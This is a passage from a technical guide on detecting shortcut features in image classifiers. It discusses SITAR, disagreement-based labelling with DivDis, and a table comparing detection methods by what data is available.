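Some methods reportedly need no exceptions, shortcut labels or extra data. *Shortcut Invariance* (Pal, Varshney and Rai, 2025) proposes one called SITAR. It learns to describe each image compactly with separate numerical factors and measures how strongly each factor correlates with the label. During training, it adds random noise to the factors, with the most noise on those that correlate most strongly, and penalizes the classifier if its output changes. This makes the classifier less sensitive to the strongest predictors, so it has to rely more on the weaker ones.

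The two-worlds argument applies here too, so SITAR replaces the missing information with an assumption that shortcuts correlate more strongly with the label than core features do. In both worlds it gives G about twice the noise variance of C, which is right in world 1 and wrong in world 2. Before using SITAR, a developer should have a reason to think the intended feature is the weaker predictor, as with noisy labels or a subtle disease.

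### Spending a few labels well

The selection step of DivDis is useful on its own. It works with any two candidate models, such as one trained as usual and one trained with G randomized. The developer runs both on unlabelled deployment cases and gets labels only for the cases where they disagree.

Suppose one model follows C and the other follows G, and G is no longer related to the label. The model that follows C is then right in three quarters of the cases where the two disagree. Labelling one of these cases identifies the better model 75% of the time, and taking the majority over 16 of them does so about 97% of the time. Randomly chosen cases would require about twice as many labels for the same result, because the models agree on half of the cases, and labelling those doesn't help to tell which model is better.

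If G still agrees with the label 85% of the time at this site, it will be right in 65% of the disagreements, so scoring them against the labels will favour the shortcut.

### Choosing a test

The methods need different things, so the choice depends mostly on what the developer has.

| What is available | What to do | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named suspect, recorded but not editable | Compare cases with the same value of the cue, or balance the training data and retrain | Fewer usable cases | Anything without exceptions in the data |
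| A named suspect and editable inputs | Randomize the cue, alone and together with other suspects | Making clean edits | Cues that nobody named |
| Two versions of the same case | Compare the model's scores within pairs; remove the varying directions with GRIT | Collecting the pairs | Cues that both versions share |
| Metadata but no suspect | Rank attributes by utility and detectability, then test the top ones | Little | Attributes that nobody recorded |
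| Unlabelled deployment data | Train disagreeing heads, and inspect the cases that divide them | Twice the computation, plus a search for a suitable network | Core features that fit the training labels poorly |
| A few new labels | Label the cases on which two candidate models disagree | 10 to 20 labels if the difference is large | Shortcuts that still hold at that site |

An audit is a sensible first step because it takes little effort and produces a list of candidate cues. Randomizing those cues then shows which ones the model uses. For images, a few properties that metadata rarely contain, such as sharpness, borders and printed text, are worth adding to the list. Disagreeing heads are worth the effort when the shortcut correlates perfectly with the label and nobody has a candidate cue, mainly because they can help find one. A person who looks at the cases where the heads disagree may recognize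 the cue, and can then test it directly by editing it.
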